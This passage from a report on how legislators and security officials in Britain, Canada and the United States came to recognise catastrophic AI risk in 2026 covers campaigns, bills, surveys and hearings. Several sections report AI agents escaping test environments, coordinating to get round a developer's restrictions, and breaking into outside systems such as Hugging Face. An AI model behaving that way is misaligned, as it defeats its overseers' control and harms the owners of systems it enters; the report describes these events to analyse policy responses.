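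Some of this interest began outside ControlAI. Iqbal Mohamed, who is not on the group's list, opened the MPs' debate on AI safety in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His examples of harm included a large cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic, that AI had carried out with little human help.

### An amendment and a bill

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, another signatory, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes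 of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment's definition of superintelligence could become the first in law anywhere. It covers AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". This defines superintelligence by the harm an AI system can do, rather than by whether it outperforms people at nearly everything, as is usual. An MP could therefore support the shutdown power out of concern about hostile hackers, without having a view on machines more intelligent than humans.

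On 8 September Sobel went much further and introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the day before. Private members' bills without government backing seldom become law, and MPs often propose them to draw attention to a subject. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue a global agreement while Britain held the presidency of the G20. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

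That letter is better evidence of conviction than the original statement, because a ban is a far more demanding request than regulation. García Martínez says she deliberately moved her meetings on to prohibition as politicians came to understand the issue. Several of the letter's best-known signers, including John McDonnell, Arlene Foster and Zac Goldsmith, had already signed the statement. The campaign seems to have deepened the commitment of existing supporters while it was adding few new ones.

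A rival explanation is the series of incidents during the summer, when AI agents belonging to several companies broke into outside systems. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons about incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. In October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents with AI agents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Sobel had tried to amend that bill in March, but Narayan gave the new threats as the reason for these steps.

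In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached some of ControlAI's conclusions in its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop" and of controls on how companies use their own models internally. Its summary refers to AI agents that broke out of test environments and entered government systems. Only one of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list. Most of the others could have met the group without signing, but the report suggests MPs did not need to join the campaign to want the government to be able to shut AI down.

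The next day Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, one of ControlAI's most prominent signatories, was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed his argument, which relied on the same incidents and on an Anthropic engineer's resignation. The briefings and the incidents probably worked together, since politicians could cite the incidents and the campaign had already found politicians willing to speak. By 30 November Burnham himself was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

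Supporters can also want more investment in AI, which their signatures don't show. Berger, one of the signatories, told Fortune that superintelligence could be an existential threat and that Britain should formally recognise it as a danger to security. In the same interview, she complained that Britain was falling behind in AI and asked for serious investment in its capabilities.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

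ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where a single employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. More than 30 had given their support by August 2026. If these supporters all sit in the federal parliament, they make up about 7% of its members, close to the British share. Canadian parliamentary committees also held hearings on superintelligence. Witnesses included Miotti and a ControlAI colleague, as well as leaders of the Future of Life Institute and MIRI. Miotti credits ControlAI's work with bringing about the hearings, which is plausible given who testified, but this is his own account.

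One employee does the same job in Germany, where the group reports briefings but not the number of supporters. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress (3%) and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. By August, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries.

ControlAI believes that support spreads within countries and, to a slight extent, between them. Its staff could tell the first Canadian lawmakers they met that dozens of British politicians had already signed. The group's view that this effect is slight seems right, since a Canadian MP's voters and party leaders care little about what members of the House of Lords think.

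### How to test the briefings

An anonymous poll would show whether MPs who haven't signed privately share the signatories' concern. Polling companies already survey MPs in confidence on other subjects and could ask about catastrophic AI risk. A random sample of 100 of the 650 MPs has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is too wide to track a rise from 7% to 12%, but it would show whether half of MPs privately held a concern that only one in 14 had publicly endorsed.

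To find out whether briefings change minds, researchers would need to choose at random which MPs to invite. Suppose they take 600 MPs who have not signed, invite 300 to a briefing now, and put the other 300 on a waiting list for a year. If a quarter of those invited accept, and 48.5% of them sign, the invitations will produce about 36 signatures, or 12% of the group. If only six MPs on the waiting list sign that year, chance could hardly explain the difference. The researchers would have to compare all 300 invited MPs, including those who declined, with all 300 on the waiting list, because MPs who accept are likely to be more sympathetic from the start.

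Signatures alone would not show whether the briefings had persuaded MPs, since an MP may sign to please a friendly visitor. Pollsters with no connection to the campaign should question both groups several months later, without mentioning the briefing. Some MPs could also receive an equally friendly briefing on AI in hospitals. If they became just as worried about catastrophe, the cause would be the attention or the news rather than the argument about extinction.

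If ControlAI is right that signatures encourage more signatures, MPs who attend briefings will influence colleagues on the waiting list, and this design will understate the effect of the briefings. Researchers could instead work in many legislatures, such as the 99 chambers of the American states. They would brief nobody in some chambers, a tenth of the members in others and half in the rest, choosing both the chambers and the members at random. They could then compare the members who had no briefing. If a larger share of them signed in the chambers where half of their colleagues had attended one, support would be spreading from one politician to another.

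## What members of Congress and US security officials believed by mid-2026

In January 2026, an analysis that used AI models to read politicians' statements found that only about 20 of the 535 members of the US Congress had publicly shown that they took AGI seriously. Between April and July, 111 people with national security experience answered a confidential survey. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. These results don't prove that security officials were more worried than politicians, because most respondents already worked on AI and politicians may not say what they think. But in both groups, more people took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously than expected it to be catastrophic.

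### What members of Congress said in public

Roe (2026) spent a few hundred dollars on the analysis in *What Washington Says About AGI* and used two AI models for most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for public statements on AI by each member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant a member did not mention China or consider it relevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one. Roe then compared the scores with each member's position on a left–right scale.

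Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. Some of them may never have heard of AGI, as Alfour suspects of most policymakers. Others may have an opinion but see no advantage in stating it, and the search probably missed quotes from a few.

Roe names 21 members who take AGI seriously, about 4% of Congress. Ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans, and one is the independent senator Bernie Sanders. One of the 21, Brad Sherman, had been warning about superintelligence for almost two decades. He had recently held up and recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, at a congressional hearing. In June 2025 Soares had reported that no member of Congress would endorse the book in public.

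The evidence for including some of the other names is weak. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican from Texas, is included because he recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, had said that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technological changes, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible could say the same.

Roe warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and that politicians often change their minds. Roe checked the article's quotations but only a sample of its scores. Roe also told a reader that a more detailed scoring method might be much more useful. Another reader, who had recently started working in policy, pointed out that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

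### Members who spoke mainly of China

Seven of the 21 members spoke only or mostly about the danger of losing an AI race to China. They were six of the ten Republicans and one of the ten Democrats, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The other 14, fewer than 3% of Congress, had expressed at least some concern about the dangers of AI itself.

Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that if America fell behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, and Roe thinks Foster understands AI safety better than anyone else in Congress. Both expect AI to be extremely powerful, but Mace mainly fears that America will build it too slowly.

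Members who speak mainly about China may still think AI is dangerous. Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, is one of the seven, but he has said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI. He thinks it is too late to stop, so the remaining question is who wins. When asked about a possible pause, Vice President Vance also showed some awareness of the danger but believed that rivals would carry on.

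Advocates who worry about catastrophe also use the language of competition, which makes politicians' statements harder to classify. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting at which Mark Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns. Beall had helped write the Gladstone report, which warned of human extinction. If a member of Congress repeated his argument, a language model might well classify the member as caring only about beating China. At the same meeting, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but he also wanted serious government funding for AI safety research.

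Some members of Congress worry about both the race with China and the technology itself. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe".

### Party lines and technical training

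Roe found no clear link between members' ideology and how seriously they took AGI. Concern about existential risk was slightly more partisan, since most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats, but Roe thought the graph otherwise looked mostly like noise. Concern also seemed higher at the political extremes than in the middle. A reader suggested this could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates and even fewer members who worry about existential risk, so hardly any dots would appear in the upper middle of the graph anyway. Roe agreed that the evidence for the pattern was not strong.

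Other analyses have found a much wider gap between the parties. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* reports that Republicans were far more likely to raise China in hearings, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and labour. The group has technology companies as partners. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which draws on a journalist's database of statements and bills, concludes that opinion now largely follows party lines, with most Democrats wanting more safeguards and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Representative Seth Magaziner told the journalist that much of the cooperation he saw when he arrived three years earlier had "ground to a halt".

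These findings mostly concern regulation, so they are compatible with Roe's. A Democrat who wants rules against biased hiring software widens the gap between the parties even if she has no opinion about extinction. The gap could still affect how recognition spreads, since a Republican who worries about loss of control may keep quiet if her colleagues see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, three of the members most concerned about safety, have some technical training. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Roe takes their training as a sign that people who know the technology fear it, but three people are too few to show that, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already interested in AI. Beyer has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction would be too large to ignore, so his concern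 does not imply that he thinks a catastrophe is likely.

### A second count in November

In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, published on 19 November, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the next Congress who had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Roe's list in January had included only five senators and nine House members who expressed concern about the dangers of AI itself.

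Most of this increase could come from the change of method. Roe listed people who took AGI seriously, whereas Amram's count could include a senator who worried about AI-made biological weapons but never mentioned AGI. Amram also searched posts on X and covered people who had just won their seats. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators and changed a few grades, but checked the House less thoroughly.

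Some of the rise is probably real, because the summer's AI incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave politicians new reasons to speak. Applying the November criteria to what the same members had said before mid-January would give a fairer comparison. Even then, some of the increase might come from members who had been worried for years but only now felt safe saying so.

Chuck Schumer, who helped arrange the Senate's AI briefings in 2023, received a B, the second-highest grade. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging him for Senate Democratic leader, received an A. Van Hollen had written that frontier AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today".

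Congress also has about 12,000 aides, who draft much of its legislation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a poll by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of aides preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. This doesn't show how many aides expect a catastrophe, because an aide could give that answer out of concern about deepfakes, data centres or human extinction. A question about catastrophic risk would be useful to add to such polls, since one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees found an aide who took the risk more seriously than the politician they worked for.

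### The survey of security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what American security specialists believe in private. It reports a survey from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, a project inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, Compton had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The project's organisers wanted to know how security officials would weigh a comparable risk from AI against its benefits.

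Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, said her organisation had previously found such people very difficult to reach.

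The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. Participants could claim $150. Sixteen of them answered in an interview.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Year when AGI will emerge | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| Year when AGI will give way to superintelligence | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
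| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure, typically from 1% to under 5% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
| Highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too unsure to say |

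Each percentage is a share of the people who answered that question, and the number of respondents varies between questions. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical.

### Why loss of control looked likelier than catastrophe

The answers about control and catastrophe seem at first to conflict. The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But only about a quarter saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe before 2050, a period more than twice as long.

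The answers make sense if respondents thought that most losses of control would not cause mass deaths. Suppose a respondent gives loss of control a 33% chance and thinks that one case in ten would kill more than 10 million people. The chance of such a catastrophe would then be 3.3%, a typical answer in the survey. If one in ten of those catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 0.3%, and most respondents put it below 1%.

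The respondents' estimates of catastrophe also had to cover deliberate attacks. Their most common worry was an adversary misusing AI, such as to make biological or cyber weapons, and 72% placed this among the top three threats to national security. An attacker can cause a catastrophe with an AI system that follows its instructions exactly, so loss of control must have accounted for only part of a respondent's estimate.

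"Outside human control" can also cover events of very different severity. A cybersecurity expert might think of an AI agent that ignores its limits for a few hours before someone shuts it down. An army officer might think of weapons that react faster than commanders can follow, since 62% of respondents named AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as one of the three main military risks. Others feared that people would gradually hand over so many tasks that they could no longer oversee them. Stix and colleagues' three grades of loss of control would separate these cases from a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, but this survey combines them all in a single percentage.

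Respondents may have given such different answers partly because they read the question differently. Their answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, with relatively few near the median of 33%. Real disagreement about AI could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would need to ask what event each person had in mind. The answer format may also have affected the results, because respondents appear to have typed in any percentage for loss of control but chosen from a list of ranges for catastrophe. Several of those ranges were low, which may have led respondents to think a low answer was normal. Karger and colleagues found that changes in presentation could greatly change estimates of this kind.

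### The risk they would accept

In the survey's best-known result, 34 of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both relevant questions (61%) judged the chance of catastrophe to be at or above the highest level they would accept. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, call this "a majority of respondents" in their foreword, but the 34 are only 31% of the 111 people who took part.

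Of those 56 people, fewer than half (about 25) placed the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept. Another nine chose the same range for both, so it is unclear which was higher. For example, someone who chose 1% to under 5% twice might expect a 2% risk and accept 4%. The other 55 people may have been just as worried but unwilling to name a figure.

Speakers at the launch overstated some of the other results. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, said that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, according to Mauro. But their median estimate of the chance was 33%, so at least half of them put it at 33% or lower. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% believed AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. In the published results, 33% believed it already did and another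 37% expected it to within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey. An official who heard the launch but didn't read the results would have thought her colleagues were more worried than they had said.

### How far the results apply to other officials

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that such a sample probably includes too many people who think AI is an important policy issue. The respondents' backgrounds support this, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs.

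The people who did not reply add more uncertainty. If all 111 participants answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave loss of control at least a 10% chance. The other 239 people invited have unknown views, so the share of all invitees who would give at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 28% (97 of 350), if none of the 239 would, to 96% (336 of 350), if all of them would.

The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme. If the people who did not reply were half as likely as the others to say 10% or more, it would be a little under 60%. The range for catastrophe is equally wide. About 29 participants put its chance at 10% or more, so between 8% and 77% of those invited would do so. These ranges apply only to the 350 people on the institute's list, whom it chose largely for their expertise, and not to the thousands of other officials who work on national security.

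The survey nevertheless shows that recognition of loss of control had reached senior levels. Nearly a hundred people, most of whom had worked in government, said in confidence that there was at least a one-in-ten chance of it within a decade. In 2020, one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees hoped that within a few years people could mention existential risk to a general without being ridiculed. By 2026, a retired three-star general was introducing a survey that asked about human extinction.

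The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It could have influenced the choice of questions or discouraged sceptics from taking part. The Institute for Security and Technology states that the survey's authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Several results are also unhelpful to a campaign against superintelligence. Most respondents thought extinction very unlikely, and a vocal minority rejected AGI and superintelligence as a basis for policy. One of that minority suspected that companies would keep redefining the terms to attract investment.

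All the answers came before the summer's main disclosures. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so that incident cannot have caused the respondents' concern about control. Asking the same people again would show how much those disclosures changed their estimates.

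### Institutions that cannot act on a warning

Many respondents thought their own institutions were not ready. When asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% laws and regulations, and 38% coordination between government and companies. One wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Others complained that colleagues were only starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier, and that the government had to rely on companies' claims because it could not test advanced AI itself.

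Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that nearly everyone who gave a written answer thought the security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. The question may have encouraged this response, because it asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which assumes there is one. Specialists also tend to think that everyone else neglects their subject. A few respondents disagreed. One thought that leaders had paid too much attention to risk, and another thought that they overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others.

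Some respondents may also have underestimated their colleagues' concern, a form of pluralistic ignorance. The survey did not ask them to predict their colleagues' answers, so its results don't reveal whether this happened. Now that the results are published, officials who worry about loss of control can see that others share their concern.

Some respondents also warned that nobody would know what to do if a sign of losing control appeared. They wrote that the government has no agreed threshold at which officials must act and no process for turning a warning into a decision. The researchers' summary presents this as respondents' clear view, but it comes from optional comments by a fairly small group. Answers to the cybersecurity questions are more systematic evidence. None of the 42 people who answered them was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded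 its limits in cyberspace, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

Many respondents who thought loss of control a serious possibility did not put safety ahead of speed. Although 87% had given it at least a 10% chance, 32% leaned towards safety when asked to balance it against the speed of AI development, while 38% chose an equal balance and 29% leaned towards speed. Those who did not favour safety may have feared that China would not slow down, as 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the US and China.

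They agreed much more on limiting particular uses of AI. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed giving AI autonomous control of nuclear command systems. Only 10% would prioritise developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Security officials have spent decades thinking about accidental nuclear war, so they can easily support a rule against letting AI launch a missile. To support a limit on training more capable AI, they would have to judge an unfamiliar danger and restrain an industry on which the government depends.

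### What experts thought governments could do

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. The experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure would be. Because the study concerned ways to prevent a catastrophe, it is better evidence of what the experts thought would work than of how likely they considered the danger.

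The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They preferred voluntary safety standards and rewards for people who find and disclose risks. They saw the strictest measures as the least promising, including mandatory audits and safety standards, and government restrictions on who may do what. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within the next five to ten years.

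This pessimism may reflect when the study took place. Romanosky and colleagues published it in March 2026 but questioned the experts in January and February 2025, when the new Trump administration was turning away from AI safety. The experts may have lost confidence because of the news, one another's arguments, or both. By the time the study came out, California, New York and the European Union had adopted mandatory rules, although California had dropped independent audits from its law.

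The security survey found more support for regulation. Among the 42 people who answered its cybersecurity section, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, though only 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The two groups answered different questions, since a person can want a rule while doubting that Congress will pass it. The RAND panel also made its forecast about Congress before 2026. In November, Amram thought some congressional action was achievable in 2027, especially if another warning incident brought public support.

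## Incidents, a resignation and new bills in the United States, April to December 2026

Three events pushed AI up the agenda of the US Congress in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within years. Members of Congress responded with proposals that ranged from voluntary guidelines to a ban on superintelligence. None had become law by early December. Many of the politicians who led the response were already worried about AI before April.

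### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress reacts to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called these focusing events, meaning sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest worse harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Attention rises sharply after such an event, and critics of existing policy are heard because nobody has had time to prepare a defence of it.

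After a disaster, groups that already have a proposal gain the most. Earthquake scientists and engineers had long pressed for research and safer buildings, so each big earthquake gave them a new chance to make their case. No comparable group of experts pressed for action on hurricanes, and after a storm Congress mostly discussed relief payments. Attention fades as the news moves on, unless a committee, an agency or a law makes the problem somebody's job. Congress had argued over a law on oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it still took another 17 months to pass it.

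The July incidents fit Birkland's definition well. The Mythos announcement and Coxon's resignation fit it loosely, since Anthropic chose when to make the announcement and the resignation harmed nobody. But politicians and the public learned of each event at the same time, so Birkland's predictions about attention and ready-made proposals are worth testing on all three.

### Mythos and the letters of May

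Most lawmakers treated Mythos as a computer-security problem. On 13 May a group of House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in software. *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, from Rep. Bob Latta's office, links the letter to Anthropic's report that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. Latta's office and MeriTalk both count 35 signers, but Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) gives 32.

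In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), the members asked for a plan drawn up with industry for handling a large number of reported flaws, more access to the new tools for trusted defenders, and advice on whether the government should help software companies cope. All three requests concern hacking, so a member could sign without having any opinion on loss of control. The 35 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many members expected a catastrophe.

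Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, went much further in a letter to five senior officials on the same day. According to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight to address emerging national security* (2026), he wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI under control, especially as companies pursued superintelligence. He asked how the government could test for loss of control, whether companies should have to report an AI system that tries to copy itself outside their control, and what would happen if a company stopped cooperating with a voluntary agreement.

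Banks nevertheless wanted America to speed up. He singled out AI that outperforms people at AI research, which could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing improvement, and wrote that the United States "must reach this threshold before the PRC". He opposed arms-control agreements with China because he expected China to cheat. His letter shows that a politician can recognise the risk of losing control of AI and still want his country to be first to build the technology most likely to cause that loss.

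Some members had voiced similar fears in April, days after the Mythos announcement, at the House roundtable where Mark Beall and Robert Atkinson spoke. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined a future ten years later in which "the house is on fire". But *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* also reports that members asked about pornographic deepfakes, energy use and how to attract AI companies to their districts.

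In April House members responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by asking the defense secretary about the flaws it had found in Linux, an operating system the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Office of Rep. Whitesides says this prevented the department from using the model to check its own systems. A House subcommittee also responded with a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the transcript.

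Eight days after that hearing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models. Two Democrats and two Republicans then asked for the legal basis and the technical evidence (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so a member who believes in catastrophic risk can still object to how the government restricts a model.

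### The July incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July concerned control of AI more directly. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own models had entered outside systems.

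Campaign groups reacted within days. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called the break-in a "historic inflection point" and demanded a congressional investigation and binding standards. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 18 other House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker to call the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. They feared that the incidents "may be the canary in the coal mine", according to Common Dreams.

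The hearings were slow to follow. In September a critic quoted by Common Dreams complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months and was prioritising a bill on college sports. The summer recess, which lasted until mid-September, explains some of the delay. Just before Congress returned, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Sam Altman about plans for a subcommittee investigation. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

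California's legislature acted sooner than Congress. Governor Newsom signed two AI safety bills around the start of September. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by the following January. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the July incidents can't have inspired them but may have made them easier to pass. The new laws partly restore the independent audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

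### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who had stayed at the company publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks said that developers believed their work could cause human extinction but continued, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought less responsible rivals would do worse.

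Hubinger's estimate should not have surprised anyone who had followed the subject. A year earlier, Anthropic's own chief executive had publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, and in July hundreds of AI company employees had asked the government for ways to slow AI research. But Coxon had given up his job, and he spoke seven weeks after an incident that made his warning easier to believe.

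Lawmakers in Washington reacted quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the warnings had "jolted awake" some of them. Lieu repeated his call for a federal law requiring developers to be able to switch their models off. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a plan for certifying new models and creating a federal agency. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a "kill switch" bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators and representatives to a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Tegmark was to discuss superintelligence, a subject he says another speaker had advised guests to avoid at a Senate forum in 2023.

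Coxon's resignation probably gave Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, a reason to hurry with a bipartisan bill they were already negotiating. LaCasse writes that the resignation largely motivated the bill. But Gold describes AI companies and campaign groups already commenting on the draft text two days after Coxon's announcement, so the senators must have begun before he resigned. The resignation also coincided with other events: Congress returned from recess the following week, and AI shares fell worldwide on 14 September after company heads called for slower development.

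Birkland's prediction about ready proposals fits these events well, for companies as much as for campaigners. The day after the resignation, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to pass a safety law. A week later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and independent audits. The coalition's letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers as proof of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". ARI had already criticised California's SB 53 as inadequate in 2025.

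### What the proposals would do

| Proposal | Risk it names | Main measures | Latest stage by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft | "Catastrophic risks"; Cruz specifies biological and nuclear threats | Developers must take reasonable care; government can block some models; federal law overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in late September |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that could disempower humanity or overthrow governments | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Sponsors presented it on 23 September; not law |
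| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block a model only by proving the danger in court; overrides some state laws | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act | Unsafe use of AI agents | Federal standards body publishes voluntary guidelines | Introduced on 3 September; not law |

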